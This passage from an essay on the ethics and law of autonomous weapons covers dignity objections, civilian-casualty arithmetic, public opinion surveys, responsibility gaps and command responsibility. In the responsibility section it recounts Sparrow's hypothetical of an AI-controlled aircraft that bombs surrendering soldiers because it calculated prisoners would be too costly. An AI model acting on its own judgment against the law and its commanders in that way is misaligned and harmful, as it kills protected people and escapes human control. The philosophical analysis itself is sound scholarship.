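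| A munition searches a district for men who match a profile and attacks them | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The objection that targeting reduces people to data places the boundary at using profiles to select people. It rules out even some strikes that humans approve, because the officer who approves the list of targets adds nothing to the scores used to compile it. But it permits the Harpy, a weapon whose target profile describes a radar and not the people beside it.

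If the person who decides to kill must be aware of the particular target, they may choose a specific lorry but may not order an attack on any lorry on the road. Target lock is then acceptable, because the operator saw the driver before the link failed. The officer with the list also meets this requirement, but only barely, because he knows whose death he is approving even if he knows little else about the man.

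The argument from mercy puts the boundary in a different place again, at the point when nobody can call off the attack. By this standard, a drone that chooses its own targets is better than a missile that a soldier aims but cannot recall, provided a supervisor has a minute to stop the drone. Taken literally, the standard would rule out rifles, because no one can recall a bullet. Its defenders therefore have to say how long an attack may continue after it can no longer be called off. A limit of a few seconds would allow rifles and perhaps the Javelin missile, but not a munition that nobody can recall and that spends an hour searching for targets.

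Saxon would limit how often, and at what speed, an army may let machines decide for it, rather than draw a line between individual weapons. He allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. Under the argument from disrespect, the boundary depends on what a society sees as contempt, so it may differ between a machine that hunts people through a town and one that sinks a warship with two hundred sailors aboard.

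## Dignity weighed against lives saved

Limiting the autonomy of weapons to protect human dignity could lead to more civilian deaths, wherever the limit is set. If autonomous weapons killed fewer bystanders than human crews do, an army that refused to use them would be accepting extra civilian deaths to protect the dignity of the enemies it kills.

### Why a machine might kill fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since 2009 that machines could come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. One of his main reasons is that a machine does not need to protect itself. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. If it carries a bomb, the soldier will die when it reaches him, so he has to decide whether to shoot while it is still a hundred metres away and he can barely see the driver. A machine can wait until the car reaches the barrier. This spares a driver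 whose brakes have failed, and the army loses only equipment if the car does carry a bomb.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) mentions other advantages that machines might have, including more kinds of sensor, faster data processing than a person could manage, and no emotions to cloud their judgement. A frightened soldier may mistake a stick for a rifle, and one who has just lost a friend may not care whether the target is armed.

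The moral argument from there is short:

1. An army may attack a certain target and can do so with either of two weapons.
2. One of them will probably kill fewer civilians and is no worse in any other way that matters.
3. It is wrong to kill civilians whom one could have spared at no cost.
4. Therefore it is wrong to use the other weapon.

The legal duty to take precautions supports the same conclusion, since it covers the choice of weapon. Kahn goes further and argues that dignity itself can require using autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer who must capture a position to stop the enemy from committing atrocities against civilians. The officer could send disciplined soldiers, but also has autonomous weapons that are even better at telling civilians from combatants. Kahn concludes that the officer must send the weapons unless something else counts against it. Opponents of autonomous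 weapons will reject this conclusion because they think killing by machine itself counts against sending them.

Arkin's point about self-protection also supports remote control. A Reaper crew is in no danger either, so it can wait. At the checkpoint, a remotely operated robot would give the driver the same extra seconds and leave the judgment to a person. The argument favours autonomy over remote control only if the software judges better than a person who is not afraid, or if remote control is impossible.

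### When remote control fails

Suppose forty tanks are approaching the army at the river crossing. The army has only six trained operators left, and jamming has cut it off from its drones, so it cannot have a careful pilot choose the targets. It can launch drones that pick out tanks by themselves, shell the whole bank with artillery, or retreat. Shelling might kill far more villagers than the drones would, and a retreat would leave the village to the invader.

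In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, Wood (2022) argues for sending autonomous weapons to countries in Ukraine's position. NATO states sent Ukraine arms but kept their troops out for fear of a wider war with Russia. Wood points out that autonomous weapons can need fewer operators, which matters a great deal to a country fighting a larger one.

Wood also thinks these weapons could make it possible to rescue civilians where governments will not risk their soldiers. In Rwanda in 1994, at least 500,000 civilians were murdered in about 100 days while the United States and the United Nations failed to act. He attributes this inaction to the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before, which had left little support for such missions. Bill Clinton later estimated that intervention could have saved 300,000 people.

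Rwanda shows how much can be at stake, but it is a poor example of what autonomous weapons could do. Many of the killers carried machetes and lived among their victims, so a weapon would have had to distinguish a man chasing his neighbour from a man running away. Autonomous weapons could more realistically have guarded a road for refugees, though someone would still have had to judge who was a refugee. Wood's argument is much stronger for the forty tanks.

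### How firm the boundary could be

Suppose human crews kill 10 civilians per 100 strikes and machines kill 6. The strikes are otherwise alike, and each kills one enemy soldier. By using machines, the army spares four civilians for every 100 soldiers it kills. Whether that justifies using machines depends on whether dignity sets an absolute limit or one that saving lives can outweigh.

The dignity objection could be an absolute bar, like the one many people would set against torturing a prisoner's child to make him talk. On this view, a benefit to some people cannot make it right to wrong someone else. A comparison with surgery in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, by the theologian and philosopher Koch (2024), helps explain why better results might not settle the matter. Most of us would let a robot remove our appendix if robots had better results than surgeons, but surgery serves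 the patient, whereas killing does not serve the person who dies. Like Docherty, Koch thinks a machine lacks the awareness that killing a human being requires.

The comparison also supports the other side, because a woman who lives next to the target, much like the patient, has a better chance of survival with the machine that has the better record. Koch has doubts about his own argument, which he says rests on moral intuition, and he advises campaigners for a ban to give weight to other arguments, such as the security risks. He adds that people hit by imprecise weapons have often died slowly without medical care, so a weapon that killed at once might even allow a more dignified death.

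An absolute bar is hardest to accept in another of Kahn's cases, where an officer's only available soldiers would probably shoot civilians, but the enemy will commit atrocities if nobody takes the position. The bar would still forbid the officer to use the machines. One coherent defence is that dignity may limit what each of us does without requiring us to minimise violations by others, just as it would be wrong to torture one prisoner to stop somebody else from torturing five. But opponents of autonomous weapons have trouble explaining what a soldier loses when a machine rather than a person kills him, while what torture does to its victim is plain. This makes dignity a weak basis for a bar that applies however many lives the machines could save.

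Dignity could instead be one consideration to weigh against others. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take a view of this kind, since they accept that saving lives may outweigh their objection. This view requires deciding how much weight dignity has. Let *d* be how much worse it is for a soldier to die by machine than by human hand, as a fraction of the badness of a civilian's death. In the example, 100 killings by machine add 100 × *d* to the harm and spare four civilians, so the machines are better if *d* is less than 0.04. Anyone who prefers human crews must therefore think that how 25 soldiers die matters more than whether one civilian lives, which few people would say.

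The weighing becomes uncomfortable when the machine's advantage is small. Suppose each strike kills one soldier, and the machine spares only one civilian, a child, per 10,000 strikes. Someone who sets *d* even as low as 0.001 must still prefer human crews and accept the child's death so that people rather than machines kill the 10,000 soldiers. Some will accept this, since societies tolerate a few deaths for many smaller benefits, such as faster roads. Others will deny that any number of slights to soldiers who will die anyway could outweigh a child's life.

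Kahn is close to the second group. He gives protecting civilians near-absolute priority over avoiding contempt for combatants, because contempt alone does not take away anyone's ability to direct their own life. He says he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically". If he is right, the dignity objection is outweighed whenever using the machine makes civilians safer, and is decisive only when the two options are equally safe for them.

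A third possibility is a prohibition that no longer applies once enough lives are at stake. Many people think this way about lying or breaking promises, which they would do to prevent a massacre but not for a small gain. The number of lives at stake in Rwanda would pass any plausible threshold. The difficulty is deciding which lives to count together. Suppose the threshold is 100 lives. A single strike by machine spares 0.04 of a life on average, far too few, but a campaign of 2,500 strikes spares 100. The threshold would then forbid each strike on its own but permit the whole campaign, and the army decides how many strikes make up a campaign. A defender of the threshold could count only lives at stake in a single emergency, when no other means would save them. This would allow the drones at the river crossing but forbid their routine use, even though routine use might spare just as many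 people over a year.

The weighted view seems most defensible when the targets are soldiers in uniform, and in that case dignity should probably get little weight. It should get more when software picks people out by statistical profile, because they have a stronger complaint about how the attacker treats them.

### Why fewer deaths per strike can mean more deaths

The comparison so far assumes that the machines and the crews carry out the same number of strikes, but one attraction of machines is speed. If the army uses them to make 200 strikes in the time that crews needed for 100, the machines kill 12 civilians, two more than the crews would have killed. The death tolls are equal at about 167 machine strikes (10 ÷ 0.06).

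| Who strikes | Civilians killed per 100 strikes | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Machines at the same pace | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| Machines at the break-even point | 6 | About 167 | 10 |
| Machines at double the pace | 6 | 200 | 12 |

If crews kill *h* civilians per strike and machines kill *m*, using machines reduces total civilian deaths only if the number of strikes grows by a factor of less than *h*/*m*, which is 1.67 in the example. If machines killed one civilian per 100 strikes, the army could make nearly ten times as many strikes and still kill fewer civilians than crews did.

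The pace of strikes already gives some reason to worry. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time in 2026, and reports of civilian casualties. Software that only proposes targets can increase the number of strikes in the same way as a weapon that attacks them.

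Extra strikes can still save lives overall. If 200 strikes stop an invasion that 100 would only have slowed, the two extra deaths may prevent many others. But if the extra 100 strikes hit targets that a slower army would have skipped, two more people die for very little benefit. A fair comparison therefore holds the military result constant, for example by counting the civilian deaths involved in stopping the same column of tanks.

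A comparison of machines and human crews must also hold the surroundings constant. Suppose both are equally accurate, killing 2 civilians per 100 strikes in open country and 18 per 100 in towns. If crews carry out half of their strikes in towns and machines only a quarter, crews will kill 10 civilians per 100 strikes overall and machines 6. The machines would look 40 per cent safer only because commanders used them less often in towns. Replacing crews with machines there would not reduce civilian deaths.

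The comparison also depends on whether the machine is measured against Arkin's frightened soldier or a calm operator with the same sensors. If software warned a crew about a child near the target, the crew's figure might fall below six, which would make the autonomous weapon the more dangerous choice. But that crew is not available in a valley where communications are jammed, so a fair comparison depends on what the army could actually do instead.

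Finally, critics fear that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. Wood replies that the United States could already defeat most of its Caribbean neighbours almost without loss and does not attack them, while heavy losses have not stopped Russia in Ukraine. Body armour and field hospitals also reduce losses for the side that has them, and nobody wants to ban those. This is a good reply to the claim that easier wars justify a ban, but deaths in any additional war still belong in the total. Wood's argument about Rwanda assumes that some governments fight more readily when their soldiers are safe, and they might not do so only in good causes.

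### What anyone has measured

There is no independent figure for how many civilians autonomous weapons kill per strike. Calculating one would require knowing how often weapons have chosen their own targets, which is unclear even for the war in Ukraine.

More is known about human crews. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian. The figure comes from campaigns against insurgents, so it would be a fair benchmark only for machines doing similar work.

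The same three researchers wrote in 2023 that no technology could yet distinguish lawful from unlawful targets as well as human judgement can. AI has improved a great deal since then, but we can't infer from better performance on ordinary images how a weapon performs in smoke, against camouflage, or when someone is trying to surrender. The 2026 reports from Iran don't settle the question either, because they concern software that helps people select targets. We also can't tell from a record pace and civilian casualties whether each strike was more or less accurate than before.

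Even an army with complete records would need roughly 700 strikes by crews and 700 by machines to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 6 civilian deaths per 100 strikes, at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that each strike kills either one civilian or nobody. After only 100 strikes each, a difference of that size could easily be luck. Until armies release such records, outsiders cannot check claims that machines kill fewer or more civilians than crews do.

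### Whether people object to the machine or to its mistakes

Polls have found substantial opposition to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent of people in 28 countries opposed them and 21 per cent supported them, in a survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, though opinions changed when people imagined another country developing them. These polls do not show whether people object to killing by machine in itself or only because they expect machines to hit the wrong people.

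Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tried to separate the two objections with an experiment on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with a pilot-controlled drone or one that chose its own target. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

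Among participants who learned nothing about the relative risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high when the text gave both drones the same risk, and about ten times higher again when the piloted drone was modestly riskier. These ratios imply that about 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone at equal risk, about 60 per cent when it was modestly safer, and about 65 per cent when it was much safer. The difference between modestly and much safer could have been chance. The small increase from 7 to 13 per cent is the least certain, because it disappeared when the researchers excluded participants who had misremembered the stated risk.

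Fear of error thus explains much of the opposition. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who received no figures, people put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because most participants still chose the pilot when the stated risks were equal. That choice put no extra lives at risk in the scenario, so it shows that they had a preference but not how strong it was. Most people apparently gave up the preference when the pilot was modestly riskier, which suggests they treated it as a small weight or a tie-breaker. Roughly a third kept the pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians. They may believe in an absolute bar or a high threshold, or they may not have believed the numbers. Some may have wanted no strike at all, because the researchers made everyone who answered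 "neither" pick a drone.

A month later, 836 of the participants answered questions meant to measure their concern for dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those with more concern were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was no longer statistically significant in the groups for whom that drone was safer. In the main experiment, nobody who explained their choice in their own words used the word "dignity". In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, but 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity.

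The pattern does not seem unique to Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was highest in China.

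In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but only the United Kingdom's average rating, 3.89, was below the scale's midpoint of 4.

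The survey also measured moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, whatever the consequences. This opposition barely predicted people's average rating of the six uses (a standardised effect of −0.02). For the fully autonomous defence system alone, the effect was a noticeable −0.17, though much smaller than the 0.74 for believing that AI benefits society. Jungherr and colleagues think the link would probably be stronger for an offensive weapon. Their study did not vary the risk of error and cannot establish causation, but it suggests that principled opposition is real and mostly limited to weapons that kill without human approval.

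People may judge weapons by their type as well as their results. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes an American experiment that randomly varied the weapon, its effectiveness and the expected civilian deaths. Expected deaths had the strongest influence on support for a strike, but people still strongly preferred some types of weapon to others, whatever the other details.

### What public attitudes can show about a moral boundary

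No survey can prove whether killing by machine violates dignity, because a majority can be wrong. If most people approved of torturing suspects, torture would still be wrong. People may also drop their preference for human control when the machine is safer, but that doesn't refute an absolute ban on killing by machine, because people often abandon principles they ought to keep.

Surveys matter more when an argument depends on what people think. The claim that killing by machine insults its victims assumes that people generally take it as an insult, and the 71 per cent who saw no difference in dignity are evidence against that, at least in the United States. The Martens clause appeals to the public conscience, so campaigners cite polls in support of a ban. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that if opposition rests mostly on fear of error, a ban might lose public support once machines become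 more accurate.

The experiments can also help people examine their own intuitions. Someone who feels sure that machines should never kill can ask whether the feeling remains when the machine is assumed to be safer. If it fades, it was probably a fear of mistakes, and better evidence about accuracy should change their mind.

This research largely leaves out the people with the most at stake. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey active conflict zones such as Ukraine, and the Americans who read about the camp in Nigeria were choosing a drone for a village where they did not live.

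## Who is responsible for a wrongful killing

Some critics think that when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone, there will often be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. They call this a responsibility gap, and they think it makes the weapons wrong to use even if they kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. Nothing has gone wrong with its sensors or its orders. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

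1. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we could fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. With an autonomous weapon, the only candidates are the programmer, the commander who sends it out, and the machine itself.
3. Holding the programmer responsible is unfair, because the machine can learn to act in ways the programmer neither predicted nor encouraged.
4. Holding the commander responsible is unfair, because orders influence the machine's choice of target but do not determine it.
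5. Holding the machine responsible makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least we owe an enemy. Someone should accept responsibility for his death, and his relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. In practice, the laws of war would also lose much of their force if there were never anyone to prosecute.

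Sparrow compares the programmer to a parent, whom we do not blame for what a child does after leaving home. The programmer may also have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and those who use it anyway then take on the risk. The commander is harder to excuse, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that go astray, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true of existing autonomous weapons. But he thinks that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a decision he did not control.

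An army could switch off or damage the machine, but Sparrow doubts that this would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. A machine that could suffer like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human would put one soldier at risk instead of another.

### Whether the commander escapes blame

The third and fourth premises assume a machine that has something like its own beliefs and values and can revise them. A munition that has learned to recognise lorries has no such beliefs or values, so the argument does not apply to most of the weapons that armies use today. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow later conceded that none of the usual criticisms rules out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles against particular targets, and he based his objection on respect instead.

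Even for more independent machines, the fourth premise is doubtful. Sparrow supports it by comparing them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be guilty themselves. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison proves the opposite. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller contrast him with the parents of two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993. If those parents could not reasonably have foreseen what their sons would do, nobody was fully responsible for the death. A commander who launches a weapon is much more like Kony than the parents, because he has armed something and sent it out to kill.

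Leveringhaus argues that a commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon is reckless if he exposes everyone in the area to an unreasonable risk. He may not know that the weapon will attack a particular convoy at noon, but he knows that it may do something unforeseen.

Commanders can be blamed for the risk they take in launching an autonomous weapon only if that risk was unreasonable. Suppose two commanders launch identical weapons after identical checks, and one weapon kills a family while the other hits only tanks. Both commanders took the same risk, so if it was justified for one it was justified for the other, and it is hard to see what the unlucky one did wrong. Someone may therefore die without anyone being to blame.

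The second premise also lists too few candidates, since other people test the weapon, buy it and write the orders for its use. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command. Spreading responsibility this way need not reduce anyone's blame. If any one of five people could and should have prevented a death, each is to blame for failing to.

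### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a shell with a hidden flaw lands short. Sparrow grants this, so his premise covers only weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, among which he counts anti-personnel mines. To condemn an autonomous weapon on the same ground, he has to show that nobody would normally be to blame for the deaths it causes, and a few unlucky cases are not enough.

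Heller, who defended autonomous weapons in a debate with Renic and Schwarz, adds that the law already excuses soldiers who make honest mistakes. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle because he believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime. Heller concludes that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers.

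Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that the existing accountability gap is not inevitable. She attributes it partly to the law, which mainly addresses intended harm, and partly to governments' lack of will to investigate unintended harm. She quotes the scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how blame disappears after an ordinary air strike. The analyst who estimated the casualties feels the commander pushed for a low figure, while the commander believes he acted on good information.

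Heller is right that ordinary warfare is the fair comparison, but as Bo argues, existing failures do not excuse new ones. A more reasonable requirement than Sparrow's would be that when someone's failure causes a death, an investigator must be able to identify who failed. This requirement does not demand a guilty person for every death, though armies already often fail to meet it.

### Blame, guilt and compensation

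"Responsible" can mean several things, including morally blameworthy and criminally guilty. A person deserves moral blame for a wrongful death if she could and should have acted differently, given what she knew or ought to have known. Criminal guilt requires more than this. War crimes generally require intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. An officer who carelessly fails to read a test report may therefore deserve blame without being guilty of a war crime.

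The duty to compensate can exist even when no individual is at fault. Leveringhaus gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States paid the families, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state could likewise pay for every civilian its autonomous weapons wrongly kill, without first proving which programmer or officer made the mistake.

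Firms could carry some of the liability too. According to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), American courts can convict a corporation of crimes its agents commit on its behalf, and can fine it or take away its licence. German criminal law does not allow this, because it ties guilt to a person's ability to choose between right and wrong. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings.

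Compensation meets only part of what Sparrow thinks we owe the dead. A widow who receives a cheque may still not know why her husband died. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) describes a right to remedy that includes both reparations and a hearing before an independent and impartial body. Without such a hearing, a rich state could treat compensation as one of the weapon's running costs.

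### A tolerated rate of failure

Engineers already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller describe a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. The driver is to blame if it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, and the builder is to blame if it collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

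They would divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities would decide how reliably a weapon must avoid civilians, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions that standard assumes. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

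Enemy civilians never agreed to this standard, so Simpson and Müller add two conditions. The weapon must expose those civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam. The dam could burst, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

However, a policy can lower the average risk while putting some people in more danger. Simpson and Müller discuss a case from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million, and 11 die. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy, even though it saves more lives, because it makes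 some people less safe for the sake of others. By the same reasoning, a weapon that makes most villagers safer but often mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers should fail their test, because it puts farmers in more danger.

Investigators can also learn very little from a single death about whether a weapon meets its standard. Simpson and Müller make this point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. Only the records of many patients can show whether it does so too often. Suppose the standard allows one civilian death per 100 attacks. A weapon that just meets it would be expected to cause three deaths in 300 attacks, but has about an 18 per cent chance of causing five or more. Ten deaths would be strong evidence of a fault, since the chance of ten or more is only about one in a thousand.

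This scheme is a good answer to the claim that a death that no one is to blame for always makes a weapon wrong to use. But it depends on an honest standard, which would normally be set by the government whose army wants the weapon. Bo points out that there is no agreement on acceptable error rates, or even on whether a weapon that is wrong half the time would be inherently indiscriminate.

### One wrongful strike with three weapons

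In a hypothetical case, a farmer is driving home at dusk with his daughter and a load of irrigation pipes. From above, his pick-up looks like one of the enemy's improvised rocket launchers. A munition hits the truck and kills them both.

A Reaper crew that fired would have watched the pick-up for ten minutes and seen everything the camera showed. They could have waited, asked for another view, or tried to steer the missile away. If the picture left real doubt, they are to blame, because they should have presumed that the driver was a civilian. If any careful crew would have made the same mistake, an investigator would look next at the intelligence officer who told them to expect launchers on that road. An honest mistake would probably not be a war crime in either case, but the investigator can still ask the pilot what she saw and why she fired.

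Now suppose the weapon was a loitering munition whose software labelled the pick-up a launcher and gave the operator fifteen seconds to approve the strike. He saw a small, blurred image and a score of 91 per cent. The engineers knew that their training pictures included hardly any farm vehicles, and the commander knew that the army would use the munition among farms, but neither knew what the other knew. The operator could have refused, the commander could have allowed more time, and the engineers could have put a warning in the manual. Each had only part of the information, so the most serious failure may be that nobody brought it together. Sparrow foresaw this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot would still be responsible for relying on false information from an AI.

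A munition that searched on its own would have found the pick-up without any person seeing the vehicle. Before the farmer left his field, the commander had approved attacks on any rocket launcher in an area of 20 square kilometres for an hour. People could have prevented the attack only before launch, by testing the software on farm vehicles, choosing a smaller area, or finding out when the farmers drove home.

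The commander's share of the blame then depends on the test report. If he read in it that the software confuses pipes with rockets, he was reckless and perhaps criminally guilty. If he never opened it, he was negligent, which deserves blame but is probably not a war crime. If the tests were thorough and the problem had never appeared, there may be nobody to blame, though the state should still compensate the family.

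As more of the targeting is delegated to AI, the human decisions that could have saved the farmer are made weeks or months before the strike instead of in the last ten minutes, and they concern pick-ups in general instead of this one. The people who make these earlier decisions can be just as culpable, but they are harder to prosecute because courts usually ask what someone intended to do to a particular victim.

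### What the law can ask of commanders

Prosecutors can use the doctrine of command responsibility against superiors who did not do the killing themselves. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, where judges held him liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is liable only if he was the superior of those who committed the crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

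The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias have proposed treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander can limit its area, change its instructions or withdraw it, much as he can with soldiers, and they think it is enough that the weapon performed the forbidden act, even though a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Spadaro rejects this because commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, including howitzers, which are not considered subordinates. The doctrine also assumes that the superior can punish offenders or report them to the authorities, neither of which makes sense for a machine. Most importantly, a superior is guilty only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine without intent cannot commit one.

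Spadaro seems right about the existing law, but the commander can still be liable. Launching the weapon was his own act, so a court can judge him for it directly, as it would an officer who ordered shelling. Command responsibility still applies to his superiors, for example to a colonel who knows that a lieutenant is deliberately sending munitions after civilians and does nothing. But if the lieutenant was merely careless and so committed no crime, the colonel is not guilty under this doctrine either.

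Strict liability would be one way to close that gap, because a court could convict someone without proving fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, report that some commentators favour it, but argue for a different approach. Strict liability suits compensation, because paying for damage does not imply guilt. Imprisoning an officer for a defect that no test could have revealed would be the injustice that Sparrow feared.

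It would be better to punish the decision to launch without sufficient knowledge. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) observes that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using their weapons, but does not require the weapons to have intentions. On this view, no one may use a system that its users cannot reliably understand in the situation at hand, and the chain of command that authorises it anyway is culpable. This would include the commander who ignored the test report.

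### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite failure is to blame someone for something they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this failure after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples are civilian. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew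 about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the aircraft, its warnings and the training.

When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. But the driver may have been looking down, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

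Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator, as it did after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the error, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Wartime investigations rarely have that much time, and they usually face more political pressure. The operator who had fifteen seconds to approve the strike on the pick-up would be an obvious person to blame, because the record would show that he approved it. An army that keeps a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame treats that person unjustly and does not help the farmer.

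Some defenders of autonomous weapons see an advantage in taking blame away from soldiers. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that young adults now carry much of the moral burden of a nation's wars, and that fewer of them would do so if machines made more of the decisions. This is a benefit if the burden passes to the generals and ministers who chose the weapon, but much less of one if nobody takes it on.

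### Delegation or missing rules

Many of the difficulties look like gaps in the rules. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, describes an "accountability gap" in which existing legal frameworks fail to attribute responsibility for violations by autonomous systems. Legislators could change those frameworks. Bo found in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so courts have not tested how existing law applies to such cases.

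Armies have also left much unsettled. In 2026 The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, published an article about a commander who has ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's AI model that he cannot fully audit. The article found that published Australian doctrine had not yet set the standard the army would hold him to. Its suggestions included having operators read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before each strike, and having units keep a record for later review. Filler makes a similar case for audit trails, which provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account and do not excuse him. Investigators might learn more about the strike on the pick-up from such records than from a frightened soldier's memory.

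Better rules would solve only part of the problem. A soldier who deliberately kills prisoners is a murderer, but if a machine kills them because of a fault, the people involved may have been only reckless or careless, and no law can truthfully call their carelessness murder. Software that has learned from examples may also fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Both possibilities come from delegation itself, and the second becomes more likely as armies use less predictable weapons in less familiar places.

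For the weapons that armies have now, missing rules and poor investigation seem to account for most of the gap in responsibility. The part that comes from delegating the decision resembles the artillery accidents that people already tolerate, as long as it stays rare. It is a good reason not to launch a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee, but not a reason to reject every autonomous weapon. Sparrow's supporters can fairly answer that the states that would have to write the missing rules would also have to pay under them, and that a farmer's family gains nothing from rules that were never adopted.

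## When human approval is a real decision

A person can approve every strike and still leave most of the targeting decision to a machine. For example, an officer is in the loop if he approves each building on a decision-support system's list after a glance at the screen, but he may not have decided anything.

One way to tell whether an officer's approval was a real decision is to ask whether he would have noticed and refused if the recommendation had been wrong. For example, the software lists a house as an enemy command post, and the officer approves the strike. If he would have approved it just as readily had the house been a clinic, his approval was a formality, even if the house really was a command post and the strike was lawful.

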